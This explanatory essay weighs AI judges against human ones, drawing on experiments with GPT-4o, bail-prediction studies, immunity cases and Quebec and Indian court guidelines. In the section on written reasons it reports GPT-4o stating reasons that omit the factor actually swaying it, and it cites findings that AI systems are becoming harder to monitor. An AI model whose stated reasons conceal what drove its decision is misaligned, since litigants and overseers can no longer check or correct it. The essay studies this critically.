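Machines have one advantage over judges, which is that a court can test whether hearings affect their rulings. It could run 1,000 old cases through a program twice, once with the transcript of the hearing and once without, and count how many rulings changed. If none did, the hearings were only a formality. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who cannot forget what the defendant said. Even if many rulings changed, the court would need to check why, since the program might be responding to eloquence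 instead of evidence.

### Do machines decide better?

Another argument for machine rulings doesn't depend on acceptance. In an influential account, the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgment. If a machine decided cases more accurately than judges, people might have good reason to obey it even if they disliked it.

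The most direct comparison is Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). They repeated an experiment in which the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal. The materials closely followed a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

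Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the general's character. The precedent was an earlier ruling that either required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, or did not, which favoured upholding it. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers regarded his character as irrelevant to the legal question.

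Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They replaced the two longest documents with summaries because the originals exceeded the model's limit. They ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times and also compared the results with those of 91 law students from an earlier study. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

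| General | Precedent favours | Judges | GPT-4o | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 100% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 72% | 61% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic general's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic one's, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. The general's character made no significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions, but the model was 22 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured doing so.

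Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. This is generous, because it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal. The law allowed this because the precedent was not binding, but the students followed it more closely. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards agreeing with the lower court.

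The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is also weaker than it looks. Based on the percentages, only eight of the 31 judges reversed the conviction, six of them in the version where the general was sympathetic and the precedent favoured upholding. In three of the reversals, the judge's written reasoning pointed towards upholding, so the judge, who had only an hour, may have entered the wrong result. With so few reversals, three such mistakes could account for a good part of the effect. GPT-4o made none in 100 runs.

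#### Newer models

Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests, mostly with newer models. In 12 of them, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But the models differed in how they treated the sympathetic general. Llama 4 Scout was easier on him than on the other general, Gemini 3 Pro treated the two about the same, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him in one of its two tests. Most of these newer models read the full documents, which may have helped them pick up details of the general's character that the summaries left out.

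GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent when the setting that controls how random its output is was 0.7, and to follow the precedent when it was 1.0. So whoever chooses a court's model and settings also influences some of its outcomes. In Albania, that power would belong to the government, which controls Diella.

### Is it a fault to ignore sympathy?

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they follow the legal rules whatever the outcome, and realists if they also let morality, policy or the consequences influence their rulings. GPT-4o behaved like a formalist. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether formalists make good judges.

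Posner and Saran lean towards seeing GPT-4o's formalism as a weakness. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, and students are not better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. This doesn't follow, because students who lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness may still answer one narrow legal question better than an expert in a hurry. Posner and Saran acknowledge that they have no objective standard for deciding whether the model or the judges did better.

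A more persuasive argument for the judges is that legislators cannot foresee every case. A judge who can bend a rule may prevent an absurd or cruel result, and Posner and Saran think this flexibility helps courts keep the public's confidence. Formalists reply that judges who bend rules also frustrate laws that voters wanted. New York, for instance, required judges to set bail based only on the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime.

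Whether a machine should ignore personal circumstances such as remorse depends on the legal question. In the war crimes case, two generals who had given the same help to the same army should presumably get the same answer about whether that help was a crime, even if one of them later apologised. Posner and Saran mention a possible exception, since remorse might be evidence of what the general had intended. At sentencing, however, many legal systems direct judges to consider remorse, illness and family circumstances, so a machine that ignored them would be misapplying the law.

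When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, the general's character still had no significant effect on its decisions. Its responses often described his later work for reconciliation as irrelevant. The instruction also stopped the precedent from influencing its decisions. A legislature that wanted its courts to show mercy could not have got mercy from this model just by instructing it. Posner and Saran did not try these instructions on the newer models, some of which may follow them better.

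### Who makes fewer mistakes about bail?

Bail is easier to study than war crimes because some of the outcomes are observable. The best-known comparison described in *Man and machine* is by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used data on real bail decisions. In their simulations, following an algorithm could have reduced the jail population by up to 42% with no increase in crime, or reduced crime by up to 25%. Crime here mostly meant failing to appear in court.

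The judges struggled most with dangerous defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. A model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

These gains are estimates, because no one knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases were assigned at random to stricter and more lenient judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues could see how some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after a lenient judge released them.

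Other results in the review are less favourable to machines. Another team found that recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool that some American courts use, produced more errors than the judges' own decisions and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges made about as many mistakes with its recommendations as without them. In one set of studies, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that if you pick at random one defendant who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool will rate the first as riskier 70% of the time.

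The case for machines is strongest when they replace only the human decisions that are predictably bad. A re-analysis of Kleinberg and colleagues' data found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes, and that an algorithm clearly improved on their decisions where they did. When the algorithm replaced every decision, whether it did better than the judges depended on how much weight different kinds of error were given.

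Every court that uses a risk score has to choose the score at which it jails people. A low threshold jails more people who would have been harmless, and a high one releases more who will offend. More accuracy would not settle where to set the threshold, because even an excellent forecaster has no special claim to decide how many harmless people a society should jail to prevent one crime. On Raz's view, the machine's accuracy could justify following its forecasts, but someone else would still have to justify the threshold.

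### Who answers for a wrong ruling?

A machine that wrongly sends someone to prison cannot lose its job, its reputation or its own freedom. A human judge can be held responsible, which is a natural reason to want one, but a recent American case shows how limited that responsibility can be.

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada judge Mari Parlade, alleging that Parlade had relied entirely on AI to rule against him in a family case. On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit. In her order, excerpted by Reason, Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", so Parlade had immunity even if the allegation was true.

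Nobody has established that Parlade used AI. In its *Order to Show Cause* in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada told Phillips to explain why it should not declare him a vexatious litigant, meaning someone who abuses the courts with repeated lawsuits. Navarro did not approve of judges delegating their work. FindLaw describes the ruling as narrow, and Volokh points out that litigants can still appeal or complain to a disciplinary body.

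But judges have immunity so that they can decide honestly without fear of being sued by the people who lose. A judge who let a program make every decision would keep this protection after giving up the work it exists to protect.

The best reply on behalf of machines is that accountability is mainly for correcting mistakes and preventing more of them, not for punishing whoever made them. A person wrongly jailed needs to be released and compensated, and the same mistake needs to stop happening. The court can do all this when software is at fault, and it can withdraw a bad program overnight, whereas removing a bad judge may take years.

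This is a good reply if the law clearly specifies who must pay and who must fix the program. Otherwise the supplier can blame the court's settings, the court can blame the supplier, and the judge who signed the ruling has immunity. A government that wanted to hand over judgment would have to settle both questions before the first wrong ruling.

### Can the loser challenge the machine?

People have to know that a machine was involved before they can challenge its ruling. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes a March 2026 report in the newspaper *La Presse* that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. The judge had used AI to write the decision. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but it would be much harder to tell that a program had misjudged real evidence.

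If a court is open about its machine, a litigant could challenge it in ways that are impossible with a judge. An expert could run the case again with one fact changed, such as the defendant's race or address, and see whether the result changed. The expert would need access to the same version of the program with the same settings.

Posner and Saran's experiment suggests that an expert might find inconsistent rulings. When the general was unsympathetic and the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 18 runs and reversed it in seven. The documents and instructions were identical, and only the number that sets the model's random choices changed. A defendant who learned this would have good reason to ask for another run.

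Human justice also involves luck. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. A court could reduce a machine's randomness by running it 25 times and following the majority. If each run had a 72% chance of upholding a conviction, the majority would uphold it about 99% of the time.

But a stable answer can still be wrong. In this example the precedent favoured reversal, so taking the majority answer would almost certainly have produced the less well-supported result. So running the same program again is a poor substitute for an appeal. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might settle low-stakes disputes where rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing its rulings as they now review the decisions of government agencies. That would give the losing party a different decision-maker, provided the judge actually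 examined the case.

### Do written reasons show how a decision was reached?

An appeal usually starts from the written reasons, so it matters whether they are sincere. Human judges' reasons are often incomplete. None of the 31 federal judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced some of them. In American trademark cases, courts say they apply tests with up to 13 factors, but a study in *Man and machine* found that judges appeared to use only two.

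GPT-4o's reasons were no more reliable as an account of how it decided. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, its answers did depend on the general's character, but its reasons never mentioned this. In another test, they gave it the version with the sympathetic general and the precedent for upholding the conviction, and told it to apply five legal philosophies in turn. It upheld the conviction every time. As a realist, it offered policy arguments for the result it had previously reached on formal grounds.

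An AI system's real reasoning may become harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make such systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers should not make AI harder to scrutinize in exchange for greater capability.

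One can reply that reasons don't have to describe what went on in the decider's mind. Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on how its author found it, and an appeal court can check whether the stated grounds support a ruling without knowing what the judge was thinking. On this view, a machine that writes legally sound reasons has done what the law requires.

That argument is convincing when the law and the facts leave only one possible answer, but in many cases sound reasons support either result. If a defendant's race decided a close bail ruling, a well-written paragraph about the seriousness of the charge would hide it. A human judge can hide the same thing. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting AI judges that decide on one basis and explain themselves on another, but their experiment suggests that democracies already accept human judges who do so.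 With a machine, at least, an expert with access can change the defendant's race and run the case again to see whether the ruling changes.

### Where courts have drawn the line

Some courts do not allow judges to delegate decisions to AI. On 31 August 2026 the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines on generative AI. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* states that judging is an exclusively human act and that no judge may delegate any part of a decision to an AI system. Judges should not use AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or write the reasons for it. They remain responsible for every error and may not blame the tool.

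The chief judges argue that AI has no judgment or conscience, does not understand the law, works in largely opaque ways and is not accountable to anyone. The first two are assertions about what AI is, and would not persuade someone who thinks a court should judge a program by its rulings. The points about opacity and accountability are stronger because they would apply even to a program that decided well.

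Under strict conditions, the guidelines let judges use AI for minor tasks, such as correcting the language of texts other than draft judgments or summarising a document. A summary must be purely descriptive, because only the judge may decide which facts are relevant. This rule will be hard to follow in practice, because every summary leaves something out, and a program that shortens 200 pages of testimony to two has already made many choices about relevance. The guidelines tell judges to check the output against the original, which partly addresses the problem, but a judge who did that thoroughly would save little time.

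The guidelines are recommendations and do not require judges to tell the parties when they have used AI. Judges can use a checklist to consider whether disclosing their use of AI would harm public confidence. This addresses perceived legitimacy, but a litigant who wanted to contest the ruling would need actual disclosure.

India's Supreme Court has proposed a similar limit in draft regulations that would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the central rule, that no judicial outcome may come from "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". The word "alone" could allow a judge to sign a machine's ruling without reading it. Regulation 20 appears to close this gap by forbidding the use of AI to reach judgments, set sentences or assess witnesses' credibility. The court published the regulations in June, and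 they were still in draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

Sahdev (2026), in *Supreme Court AI rules*, accuses the Indian court of hypocrisy because judges would protect people from algorithms in bail hearings while other algorithms can still reject their loan applications and insurance claims. This is a fair challenge to lenders and insurers, but there is a reason to be stricter with courts. Someone whose insurer's software wrongly rejects a claim can ask a judge to overrule it. If the court also relied on software, that person might never reach a human who could correct the mistake.
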